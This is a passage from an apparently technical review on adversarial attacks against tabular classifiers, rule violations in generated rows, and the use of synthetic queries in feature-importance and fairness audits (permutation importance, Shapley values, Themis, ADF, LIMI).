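On larger images and a model trained to resist attacks, restricting the search to a 16 by 16 grid improved both measures. The FID fell from 1.54 to 0.31, and the success rate, averaged over 25,000 queries, rose from 34% to 78%. The attacker had fewer directions to explore, so it could estimate the useful one from fewer labels.

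With another attack, Sign-OPT, the 4 by 4 grid instead raised the FID on CIFAR-10 from 0.023 to 0.252. A second measure, which tracks how different two pictures look to people, did not clearly improve with smaller grids, even where the FID fell sharply.

Tables have no neighbouring pixels, so an attacker needs another way to find columns that change together. Principal components, the straight directions in which real rows vary most, could replace the grid. For the two debts, the attacker would search along their sum and ignore their difference. Unlike enlarging a grid, this requires real rows or at least the correlations between columns. Principal components also capture only linear relationships and don't keep categories valid.

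### Why generated rows break rules

A generator learns from examples what real rows look like, but nothing in ordinary training forces it to respect exact rules.

Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, tested how often generators break known rules. Each rule was a linear inequality involving up to 17 features. For instance, a patient's highest recorded haemoglobin level cannot be below the lowest. The researchers trained five generators (WGAN, CTGAN, TableGAN, TVAE and GOGGLE) on six tables with up to 31 rules each. The first three are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce rows that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. TVAE is a variational autoencoder.

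On one table, every row that WGAN generated broke at least one rule. On another, more than 95% of the rows from each of the five generators broke at least one.

Rates this high can occur even when the rows are close to valid. Suppose many applicants have no credit-card debt, so their total debt equals their mortgage debt. A generator that reproduces both values with a random error of one euro will put the total below the mortgage about half the time. With five such rules and independent errors, only about 3% of these rows would obey them all.

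A generator can also produce few valid rows even when each rule holds most of the time. If a table has 90 rules and each independently holds for 95% of generated rows, only 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%, of rows obey all of them. For half the rows to be valid, each rule would have to hold for 99.2% of rows. Real violations often occur together, since one wrong value can break several rules. If the same 5% of rows broke all 90 rules, the other 95% would be valid.

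*Ripple Perturbations Through Structure* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counted rule violations by the VAE attack on the five TabularBench tables. The table below gives the share of altered rows that broke at least one rule, averaged over five target models. The last column gives the share of rows that would have to obey each rule to produce the VAE attack's figure, if all rules were independent and equally hard to satisfy.

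| Dataset | Features | Rules | PGD | VAE attack | Implied compliance per rule, VAE attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (loans) | 28 | 9 | 58.5% | 45.6% | 93.5% |
| URL (phishing) | 63 | 14 | 32.4% | 38.2% | 96.6% |
| WiDS (intensive care) | 186 | 31 | 45.6% | 42.9% | 98.2% |
| CTU (network traffic) | 756 | 360 | 72.1% | 75.4% | 99.6% |
| Malware | 24,222 | 7 | 25.2% | 32.8% | 94.5% |

The VAE attack broke rules more often than PGD on three of the five tables, although PGD does nothing to keep its outputs near real rows. The VAE attack did worst on CTU because each row there must satisfy 360 rules, even though the implied compliance with each rule was highest on that table. The table with the most columns had the lowest violation rate. Zhou and colleagues ran the VAE attack with its original settings, which He and colleagues had chosen for tables with at most 86 features, so a larger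 or better-tuned autoencoder might do better on the wider tables.

### Building the rules into the generator

Stoian and colleagues add a constraint layer that corrects each generated row. The layer processes the features in a fixed order. For each feature, it calculates the lowest and highest values the rules allow, given the features already processed, and moves any value outside this range to the nearer limit. Beforehand, the method combines the rules so that no value chosen for an earlier feature can leave a later one without a permitted value.

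Suppose a generator returns a mortgage debt of 120,000 euros and a total debt of 100,000. If the layer processes the mortgage first, it raises the total to 120,000. If it processes the total first, it lowers the mortgage to 100,000. Both rows satisfy the rule but describe different applicants.

Stoian and colleagues prove that every corrected row satisfies all the rules, provided the rules don't contradict each other. They can add the layer after training, or include it in training so that the generator learns to work with it. An attacker could put the layer after a VAE's decoder, because gradients can pass through it. However, someone has to supply the rules, and the layer handles only linear inequalities between continuous features, so it would not enforce the loan instalment formula when the amount, rate and term all vary.

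Corrected rows can still look artificial. When the layer corrects a row, it moves at least one value to the edge of what the rules allow. If it corrects 30% of generated applicants by raising their total debt to equal their mortgage debt, 30% of the output will have no credit-card debt, whatever the real share is. In Stoian and colleagues' tests, the layer improved scores for resemblance to real data and for usefulness in training other models by at most 6.5%.

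### Telling generated rows from real ones

The classifier two-sample test needs no rules to measure how well generated rows match real ones. The tester mixes real and generated rows, trains a classifier to separate them, and measures its accuracy on held-out rows.

The accuracy gives a lower bound on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of rows. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let A be the set of rows that the detector labels as generated, and let G(A) and R(A) be the shares of generated and real rows in that set. The detector's balanced accuracy is

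a = ½ [G(A) + 1 − R(A)],

so G(A) − R(A) = 2a − 1. The total variation distance is the largest such difference over all possible sets, so it must be at least 2a − 1. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 90% therefore proves a distance of at least 0.8. A detector at 50% proves nothing, because a better one might succeed.

The test can detect rows that are too regular. In the two-debt example, the decoder always returns equal debts, but the difference between a real applicant's two standardised debts has a standard deviation of 0.32. A detector that flags any row whose debts differ by less than 0.01 would catch every decoded row and only about 2.5% of real ones. Its balanced accuracy would be about 98.7%, so the distance is at least 0.97. An outlier test would miss the decoded rows, because each one lies exactly where real applicants are most common.

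Zhou and colleagues report how often a weaker kind of detector, an isolation forest, flagged altered rows. An isolation forest learns only from real rows. It splits the data at random and flags rows that become isolated after few splits. It flagged between 48% and 93% of the successful rows from the VAE attack, depending on the table. PGD's rows were easier to detect on three tables but slightly harder on the other two, including WiDS, where the forest flagged 90.4% of PGD's rows and 92.7% of the VAE attack's.

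The meaning of these figures depends on the forest's false alarm rate. If it also flagged 10% of real rows on WiDS, the distance between the altered rows and the real ones would be at least 0.83. The altered rows should be compared with the real rows the attacks started from. On CTU, the attacker wants to disguise botnet traffic, which makes up less than 1% of the table and may look unusual even before it is altered. The 80% detection rate there may therefore be partly due to how unusual the original rows were.

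A high detection rate also hinders membership attacks more than evasion attacks. An evasion attacker needs only one row to pass. If 7.3% of altered rows escape detection and the attempts are independent, this takes about 14 attempts on average, and the attacker can screen rows privately with the same kind of detector before submitting any. A membership attacker who averages the model's outputs over thousands of altered copies cannot rely on a few that escape detection.

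### Small tables and rare records

The VAE attack encodes and decodes each row, which changes it even without a perturbation. On the German credit table, the autoencoder reproduced only 74% of the categorical values correctly. If errors in the 11 categorical features were independent, about 4% of rows would keep every category intact. He et al. attribute the attack's failure on this table to its 1,000 rows, too few to train the autoencoder well.

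With more rows, the errors were smaller but still accumulated across columns. On Phishing, the autoencoder reproduced 95.5% of categorical values. Again assuming independence, about a quarter of rows would have no errors across the 29 categorical features. The 57 numerical features had an average squared error of 0.15 in standardised units, so reconstruction moved a typical row by about 2.9 before the attack changed anything. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a row of 600 columns slightly less, by about 2.4.

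These errors are systematic. An autoencoder tends to replace unusual combinations of values with common ones, because its code is too small to keep variation that few rows share. In the two-debt example, an applicant with the unusual values 1.5 and 0.5 decodes to the ordinary values 1 and 1. The attacker then searches around an ordinary applicant instead of the one whose prediction matters.

Average reconstruction scores can hide a decoder's failure to reproduce rare values. If a diagnosis occurs in 0.1% of patients, a decoder that never returns it is right 99.9% of the time. Training may not correct the error, because it adds little to a loss averaged over all patients. The diagnosis may also be missing from the training data. In a training set of 800 rows, the chance that no patient has it is 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 45%.

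Wide tables make the shortage of rows worse. The larger autoencoders used by He and colleagues have 128 units in the first layer. On the Malware table, which has 24,222 columns and 17,584 rows, that layer would need about 3.1 million weights, and the decoder's last layer about as many. Regularisation can make such a network workable, but the rows still contain few examples of any particular combination of values.

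In He and colleagues' tests, changing the type of generator did not solve the problem. A GAN reproduced 12% of the categorical values in the Adult dataset, compared with 99% for the VAE. GANs learn to produce convincing rows, but their training does not directly optimize for reproducing a particular one.

### Association and the direction of dependence

Zhou and colleagues criticise generative attacks such as the VAE attack because they learn which values occur together but not which values determine others. Income determines a person's tax bracket, for example, but changing the recorded bracket does not change the income. They argue that attacks that don't learn these dependencies produce rows that are statistically likely but make no sense.

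Their alternative, the Likelihood-Constrained Structural Attack (LCSA), starts by learning a network of equations from the data. Each equation predicts one column from others, called its parents, and no chain of parents may lead back to its starting point. LCSA fits ten versions of the network to random subsamples of the data. When the attack changes one column, it passes the effect on to the columns that depend on it. The total change in column j is

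δ_j = ν_j + average over the ten versions of [f_j(altered parents) − f_j(original parents)],

where ν_j is the change that the attack makes to the column directly and f_j is the learned equation for that column. LCSA also rejects a row if the equations make it too much less probable than the original.

Suppose the equations have learned the loan formula. If LCSA raises the amount from 10,000 to 11,000 euros, the instalment rises from 332 to 365 euros. But the amount stays the same if LCSA lowers the instalment directly, and the probability check penalises the mismatch.

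Regardless of direction, LCSA has an advantage over an autoencoder because it adds predicted changes to the original row instead of reconstructing the whole row. If every ν_j is zero, the row stays the same, so an applicant with an unusual combination of debts keeps that combination.

Direction cannot by itself explain why a generated row is unrealistic. For any two columns a and b,

p(a) · p(b | a) = p(b) · p(a | b),

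so the probability of a row is the same whichever column comes first. A generator that had learned the joint distribution perfectly would produce realistic rows without knowing any directions. Direction matters for what happens when an attacker changes something in the world, such as asking for a larger loan. Data alone often cannot settle it, either. If two debts follow a joint normal distribution, an equation that predicts the first from the second fits exactly as well as the reverse.

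Much of the evidence for LCSA comes from a test that favours it. Zhou and colleagues compared seven attacks on five tables and five neural networks, under two limits on the size of the change. LCSA lowered accuracy the most in 45 of the 50 combinations. But an altered row counted as a success only if it was sufficiently probable under LCSA's own learned equations, which the other attacks were not designed to satisfy.

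Tests on artificial data avoid this circularity because the true equations are known. In one test, four columns formed a chain in which each depended on earlier ones. All three attacks reduced the model's accuracy to between 12% and 15%. LCSA's rows deviated from the true equations by 0.14 on average, compared with 1.28 for the VAE attack and 1.42 for PGD. The artificial tables have only four columns and very little noise, so their equations are much easier to learn than those of a wide real table.

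The real tables' explicit rules provide another independent check. LCSA broke at least one rule in 4% of rows on URL, 8% on Malware, 13% on WiDS, 23% on LCLD and 52% on CTU, less often than the VAE attack on every table. The isolation forest also flagged fewer of LCSA's rows, between 10% and 53%. These results support the method as a whole but do not show how much the directions contribute. The right comparison would be with a version that has equally detailed equations but no directions.

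Realistic changes may also work better against models the attacker has never seen. Zhou and colleagues altered rows from the URL table to fool a neural network, then tested them on XGBoost, a boosted-tree model that classified 97.4% of unaltered rows correctly. Its accuracy was 78.5% on PGD's rows, 49.4% on the VAE attack's and 32.4% on LCSA's. A possible explanation is that two models agree more closely where they had training data than in directions that training didn't constrain. However, the test again treated a row as a failed attack if it violated LCSA's equations, so some of PGD's rows may have fooled XGBoost without being counted as successes.

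## Audits that rely on synthetic inputs

Auditors who want to know what a lender's model relies on often query it about made-up applicants. One kind of audit measures how much each feature matters to the predictions. Another changes a protected attribute, such as sex, and checks whether the decision changes. Both replace some values in a row and keep the rest, so the values in the new row may be inconsistent with each other.

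### Permutation importance

In 2001, Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts after the auditor shuffles one column. For column j, it is

(1/N) Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))],

where xᵢ′ is row i with its value in column j replaced by the value from a randomly chosen row, and L measures the prediction error. Shuffling preserves the column's own distribution but breaks its connection to every other column. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the auditor ask about pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

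To test whether such rows distort the results, Hooker and Mentch simulated data with a known right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten columns plus a little noise. The weights were 1 for x₁ to x₅, 0 for x₆, and 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for x₇ to x₁₀. They trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression on 2,000 rows, and repeated the experiment 50 times.

When all columns were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for all three models. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network appeared to rely more on these two columns than on x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same weight. The two columns often ranked above x₉ as well, although its weight is larger. The ranking for the linear regression stayed correct because its permutation importance is, on average, twice the squared weight times the column's variance, which does not depend on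 the column's correlation with others.

The error therefore required both correlation and a model that behaved differently on shuffled rows than on real ones. A simpler simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Almost no training row combined a high x₁ with a low x₂, so for such a row some trees returned an average from rows with a similar x₁ and others from rows with a similar x₂. Shuffling x₂ then changed the forest's predictions, which made an irrelevant column look important. Neural networks trained on different samples made similar predictions where there was data and different ones where there was none, and this variation also inflated the importance of x₂.

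More training data helped. With weak correlation, the error disappeared in larger samples, and with strong correlation it shrank.

Hooker and Mentch recommend replacing the column with values that fit the rest of the row, or retraining the model without the column's information. Several versions of these methods gave similar rankings in the simulation. In real data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high when they shuffled it and kept the original model, but low when they retrained the model on the shuffled data. They published a later version of the work with Zhou in 2021.

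Retraining without temperature avoids impossible queries, but it measures how well a new model predicts without temperature rather than how much the audited model depends on it. The new model may predict very well if the month and season are still available, even though the audited model may depend heavily on temperature. An outside auditor who can only send queries also cannot retrain the owner's model.

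### Shuffling only what the other columns cannot predict

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, keep the model and restrict the shuffling. They predict the column from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors and add them back to the predictions. In the lender's example, an applicant with a large mortgage would still get a large total debt, and only the small deviation from the predicted amount would change.

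These audits convert each column to a normal distribution by rank, generate new values, and convert those back, which keeps them within the observed range. If the converted columns are jointly normal, the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones. Real tables may not meet this condition, especially if they contain exact rules or many categories.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-column test. With a correlation of 0.9, ordinary shuffling gave x₁ an importance close to 0.167 for the linear regression and the neural network, the same as with independent columns, and a higher importance for the forest. Restricted shuffling lowered the importance to about 0.033 for the regression and the network, with more variation for the forest.

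The value 0.033 measures what x₁ adds to the other columns. Borgonovo and colleagues treat it as correct because x₂ already supplies most of the information in x₁. Hooker and Mentch used the weights as their standard. The weight of x₁ is still 1, so by that standard the correct value is 0.167, which measures how strongly the formula responds to x₁.

On real data, ordinary shuffling can produce figures that make no sense under either standard. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression to the Boston Housing data, which has 506 rows and 13 features, and included the 78 products of pairs of features as extra terms. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house prices is only 84. Restricted shuffling raised the error by 0.72.

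How much shuffling distorted the importance scores depended heavily on the type of model. Products of features can become very large when shuffling pairs two values that never occur together. A random forest cannot predict outside the range of the training outcomes, so shuffling distorted its scores much less. For the neural network, ordinary shuffling made access to highways look about four times as important as restricted shuffling did.

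### How Shapley values divide the credit

Permutation importance describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Shapley values, which the SHAP software estimates, explain a single prediction. They come from a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. With M columns, the credit for column j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

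where S runs over every set of columns that does not include j. The value v(S) is the average prediction when the columns in S keep the applicant's values and the auditor fills in the others. The factorials average the effect of adding column j over all possible orders of the columns. All the credits together equal the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

The formula doesn't specify how to fill in the columns outside S. In independent replacement, the auditor copies them from a randomly chosen row, regardless of the applicant's values. In conditional sampling, the auditor draws them only from rows that match the applicant in the columns of S.

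Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, the two columns are always equal, both have mean 0, and the applicant's record is (1, 1). The table gives v(S) for each choice.

| Columns that keep the value 1 | Independent replacement | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when x₂ keeps its value. Independent replacement draws x₁ from all rows, so the average prediction is 0. Conditional sampling draws x₁ only from rows with x₂ = 1, where x₁ is also 1.

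With two columns, each credit is the average of two differences. Under independent replacement, x₁ gets ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1 and x₂ gets ½[(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0. Under conditional sampling, each gets ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.5. The credits for the same model and applicant are therefore (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5), depending on the method.

Independent replacement also gives different credits to models that always agree on real rows. For this applicant, the functions x₁, x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ from the earlier example get credits of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4). Conditional sampling gives all three (0.5, 0.5).

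### True to the model

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent replacement. They object that conditional sampling gives credit to x₂, a column the model ignores. In their view, an explanation should describe how changing an input affects the output. The model accepts any combination of inputs, so it doesn't matter that x₁ and x₂ always match in the real world.

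Causal theory distinguishes between observing a value and setting it. An auditor who observes x₂ = 1 can infer that x₁ is probably 1 too, but setting the model's x₂ input to 1 leaves the x₁ input unchanged. Averaging over the other inputs without conditioning on x₂ therefore gives the effect of setting x₂.

Janzing and colleagues tested independent replacement and conditional sampling on linear models, including models built from smartphone sensor data with 561 features. Each run used only four randomly chosen features, three to predict the fourth. Independent replacement came closer to the correct credits, which they defined as each feature's weight times its distance from the mean. Independent replacement gives this same credit for any linear model, so the experiment could not have favoured conditional sampling. The experiment also does not show how either method works with 561 columns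 at once.

An explanation that is true to the model also reflects its behaviour on rows that never occur. The credits (5, −4) correctly describe 5x₁ − 4x₂, but they may mislead an applicant who cannot change one column without the other. In a model with many interactions, such rows can produce extreme credits. Borgonovo and colleagues used SHAP to explain their regression's prediction for a house valued at $8,800. The model predicted $6,000, but the property tax rate received a credit of $448,000. One of the rows used to calculate that credit had a predicted price of about minus one million dollars.

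### True to the data

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues that an explanation should depend only on the model's behaviour on realistic rows. It uses a model that detects outliers to show how replacing feature values independently can go wrong.

In the simulated table, all 20 columns of a normal row were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In an outlier, the first five columns were close to one of these values and the remaining 15 were close to the other. The detector classified every row correctly. An explanation counted as correct if it gave the five largest credits to the first five columns.

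With independent replacement, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and about two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional sampling made far fewer errors. Independent replacement does worse because it often creates outliers. If the auditor keeps some columns of a row whose values are close to 0 and copies the rest from another row, the other row's values are close to 1 about half the time, which makes the combined row an outlier.

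Frye and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict income from US census data. They trained the second so that changing the sex column had little direct effect on its output, but the two networks still made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Independent replacement gave sex an average credit of zero in the second network, while conditional sampling gave it similar credit in both.

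Both results can be correct. Independent replacement shows that the second network hardly uses the sex column. Conditional sampling shows that it still treats almost everyone as the first network did, presumably because other columns reveal the same information.

An auditor cannot tell from conditional sampling whether a model uses sex or only columns related to it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a model to predict deaths from four features, including age and waist circumference but not body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, conditional sampling still gave it credit. They suggest that this could help auditors find hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, although a simple correlation analysis could also find related columns.

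### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that neither method is right in general. A refused applicant wants to know what to change to get a loan, so the explanation should be true to the model. The explanation should be true to the data for a biologist who wants to know which genes affect a disease and has little interest in any one model.

For the first case, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. They ranked each applicant's features by credit and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the feature with the most credit. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the credits came from independent replacement.

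This result follows from the use of logistic regression. In such a model, setting a feature to its mean changes the score by exactly the credit that independent replacement assigns to that feature, so no other ranking of features can lower the score faster. The test also assumes that applicants can change each feature separately, but they cannot change a loan amount without changing its instalment.

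For the second case, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended only on 40 randomly chosen genes, then fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one column from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional sampling spread the credit over the whole group and found more of the 40 genes.

Changing the model worked about as well. With an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated columns, independent replacement found a similar number of the genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the calculations for conditional sampling took six hours on a laptop. Those calculations also assumed that the columns were jointly normal, a much simpler case than a table with categories and rules.

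*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) also makes the choice depend on the auditor's question. It treats unrealistic queries as a drawback when the auditor wants to know which features carry information about the prediction. It also adds confidence intervals for conditional importance. Two widely used kinds of estimate in the shapr and xplainfi software lack these intervals, which makes it hard for an auditor to tell a small importance value from an estimation error.

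People who read explanations may prefer the less realistic method. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) asked analysts to judge several versions of Shapley values. The analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a version that draws each missing column separately, which breaks even the relationships among the replaced values. Its explanations may be clear but still depend on rows that no customer could submit.

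### What conditional sampling costs with many columns

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v(S) for every set of columns. With M columns there are 2ᴹ sets, or 16,384 for the 14 features of Adult, and each additional column doubles the number.

An auditor using independent replacement can calculate v(S) by copying values between rows and querying the model. Conditional sampling also requires estimating how the missing columns depend on those that keep their values, and this relationship differs for each set S. Matching real rows works only in small tables. Frye and colleagues could match rows in a table with ten yes-or-no columns because people often shared the same answers.

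In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) used TabPFN to estimate v(S) without training a new model for each feature set S. Explaining the predictions for 162 people in Adult took about three days on a graphics processor. The tree-based method they compared it with was slightly more accurate but took 35 days on ordinary processors. The times are only roughly comparable because the hardware differs.

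TabPFN normally averages several predictions. Using one prediction reduced the time to about 11 hours with little loss of accuracy. If each set took the same amount of time, a table with 20 columns would still take 64 times as long, or about a month.

The benefit of conditional estimates depends on how closely related the columns are. Olsen and Christensen measured the squared difference between the estimates of v(S) and the model's actual predictions. On a table of shellfish measurements with an average correlation of 0.89, the error was 8.7 for independent replacement and 1.1 for TabPFN. On Adult, the errors were 0.041 and 0.029. This measure favours conditional estimates by definition, so it shows how far apart the methods are but not which is right.

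An auditor can avoid evaluating v(S) for exponentially many sets of columns by sampling some of them. Frye and colleagues trained one network to estimate v(S) for any set. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, its squared error was 0.012, compared with 0.045 for independent replacement. This result may not carry over to a hospital table with thousands of rare diagnoses, which may be harder to predict from each other than neighbouring pixels are.

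The auditor would also have to trust the network that fills in the missing values. If that network has learned the relationships between features badly, the explanation will reflect its errors as well as the model's behaviour. Generative models often break exact rules, so conditional sampling in a wide table may still produce applicants who could not exist.

Unrealistic queries also make auditors easier to deceive. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model can hide discrimination by answering recognisably artificial audit queries differently from real ones.

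### Changing a protected attribute

A common test for discrimination changes a protected attribute and holds everything else fixed. If a lender's model refuses a woman but would approve the same application from a man, the auditor counts this as discrimination.

One of the two applications may be impossible. Adult records each person's sex and, in a column called "relationship", whether the person is a husband, a wife, a child or something else in the household. Changing a husband's sex to female while leaving "relationship" unchanged produces a female husband, a combination that practically never occurs in the 1994 census data. Husbands and wives make up about 45% of Adult's training file, so the usual test produces a contradictory record for nearly half the people in it.

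A synthetic record with contradictory values, such as a female husband, can produce a false alarm. Suppose a decision tree predicts a high income for every husband and every wife and a low income for everyone else. The tree splits on sex first, then checks whether a man is a husband or a woman is a wife. A female husband goes down the women's branch and is not recorded as a wife, so the tree predicts a low income. The test reports discrimination, although the tree treats married men and married women alike.

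The same test can also miss discrimination. Suppose a model adds 0.8 to an applicant's score for being a husband and 0.2 for being a wife, and ignores the sex column. Changing only the sex column has no effect on the score. Changing "husband" to "wife" as well lowers it by 0.6, which may turn an approval into a refusal.

Changing both columns solves this problem, but the auditor then has to decide what else should change. Women and men in the Adult dataset also differ in their occupations and working hours. If the auditor adjusts those too, the test measures the effect of everything associated with sex; otherwise, it measures the effect of sex among people with the same occupation and hours. The dispute over Shapley values concerns the same choice.

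### Generating test cases

Auditors can apply the test to existing records, but several tools also generate synthetic applicants to find more cases. *Fairness Testing* (2017) introduced Themis, which measures discrimination by how changes to an attribute affect a program's output. According to *Fairway* (2020), Themis chooses random values for all attributes. Aequitas, a later tool, also starts from random values, but then produces more cases by perturbing each discriminatory one it finds.

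Random values rarely describe a possible person. In the Adult dataset, "relationship" has six values, including husband and wife. If a tester draws every column independently and uniformly, a third of the invented people are spouses, and half of those have a sex that contradicts the label. Adult also stores education twice, as one of 16 categories and as a number from 1 to 16, and the two columns agree in only one row out of 16. Only about 5% of the rows would pass both checks, and further checks, such as one for 17-year-olds with doctorates, would rule out more.

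ADF uses the model's gradients to search more efficiently. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) describes how ADF first moves rows toward the decision boundary, where a small effect of sex or race is enough to change the class, and then searches around each discriminatory case for others. The paper's tests covered 22 benchmarks based on five datasets.

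LIMI, the method in *Latent Imitator* (2023), searches for natural cases without access to gradients. It approximates the model's decision boundary in the latent space of a generative adversarial network. It then moves random latent codes to this approximate boundary and tests two candidates near each one. The resulting rows should look more like real people than rows made by changing columns directly.

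A natural row can still be paired with an unnatural one. If LIMI generates a realistic row for a husband, changing only the sex produces a female husband, the same contradiction that this change would produce in a real record. A naturalness score should therefore cover both rows in the pair.

The number of cases a tool finds is also a poor measure of how many people the model discriminates against. Suppose being female lowers a score by 0.01. A search near the decision boundary could find thousands of invented applicants whose class changes with their sex. If real applicants' scores are normally distributed around the boundary with a standard deviation of 2, a change of 0.01 would affect the decision for only about 0.2% of them.

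Random tests can also miss discrimination that affects real applicants. If a model discriminates only within a group that makes up 30% of real applicants but one in a million random rows, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it.

Even so, unrealistic tests may help an auditor compare models. *FairLay-ML* (2023) compared Themis's group discrimination score with a measure of how much a model's error rates differ between groups. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the model with the higher Themis score was also less fair by the other measure. If each comparison were an independent coin flip, the chance of at least 20 agreements would be about 0.08%. This result supports using the scores to rank models, but does not show that a score is the share of real people affected.

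Discrimination tests commonly use small tables such as Adult, with 14 features, and German credit, with 20. In a wide table, the auditor has to preserve many more relationships between features. In hospital records with thousands of diagnosis columns, changing a patient's sex may contradict codes for pregnancy, prostate disease and many other conditions. The auditor could write rules for the obvious contradictions, but would probably miss weaker relationships that the model has learned.

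### What one contradictory case can establish

If changing only the protected column changes a prediction, the model's output depends on that column for at least some inputs, even if the altered row is unrealistic. For example, if the prediction for a husband changes when the sex column is switched from male to female, that one case refutes an owner's claim that the model never uses sex.

If the model is a logistic regression without interactions, an auditor can measure the weight it gives to sex by testing an impossible applicant, and the result also holds for real applicants because the same weights apply to every row. The share of decisions that sex changes still depends on how close real applicants' scores are to the decision threshold.

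In a decision tree or a neural network, changing the sex column may affect the output only on rows that nobody submits. The auditor has to repeat the test on plausible rows before concluding that the model harms anyone. A row with contradictory values can still suggest which columns interact with sex and where to look for real examples.

Finding no changed predictions is weaker evidence. It may mean that the model doesn't use the protected column, that the search missed the relevant rows, or that other columns carry the same information.

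### Real records and matched pairs

Real records show how the model treats the people it was built for. An auditor can compare approval rates for men and women or, if the true outcomes are known, how often the model wrongly refuses each group. These comparisons also capture discrimination through columns related to sex. Because the rows look like ordinary applications, the model cannot identify them as artificial queries and treat them differently.

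A difference in approval rates does not show its cause, however. Women may receive fewer approvals because the model uses sex, because it uses a related column, or because their incomes are lower on average. Auditors can narrow down the cause with matched pairs. They look for a real man and a real woman with the same income, debts and occupation, and compare the model's decisions on the two unaltered rows.

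In Adult, exact matching on "relationship" would exclude almost every husband and wife, since almost no woman is a husband. The auditor can match husbands with wives by treating both as spouses, but this again requires a judgement about which of the groups' circumstances should count as the same.

Matching becomes harder very quickly as columns are added. Suppose two random people have a 50% chance of agreeing on each column, independently of the others. Pairing each of 1,000 men with each of 1,000 women gives a million pairs, and about 61 would agree on all 14 columns. With 100 columns, even a million men and a million women would almost certainly contain no exact match. Dependence between columns makes matches more common, but numerical columns such as income make them rarer.

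Auditors of wide tables can instead match people on a few columns they consider relevant, or accept small differences. Some of the difference between the decisions may then come from the columns they did not match.
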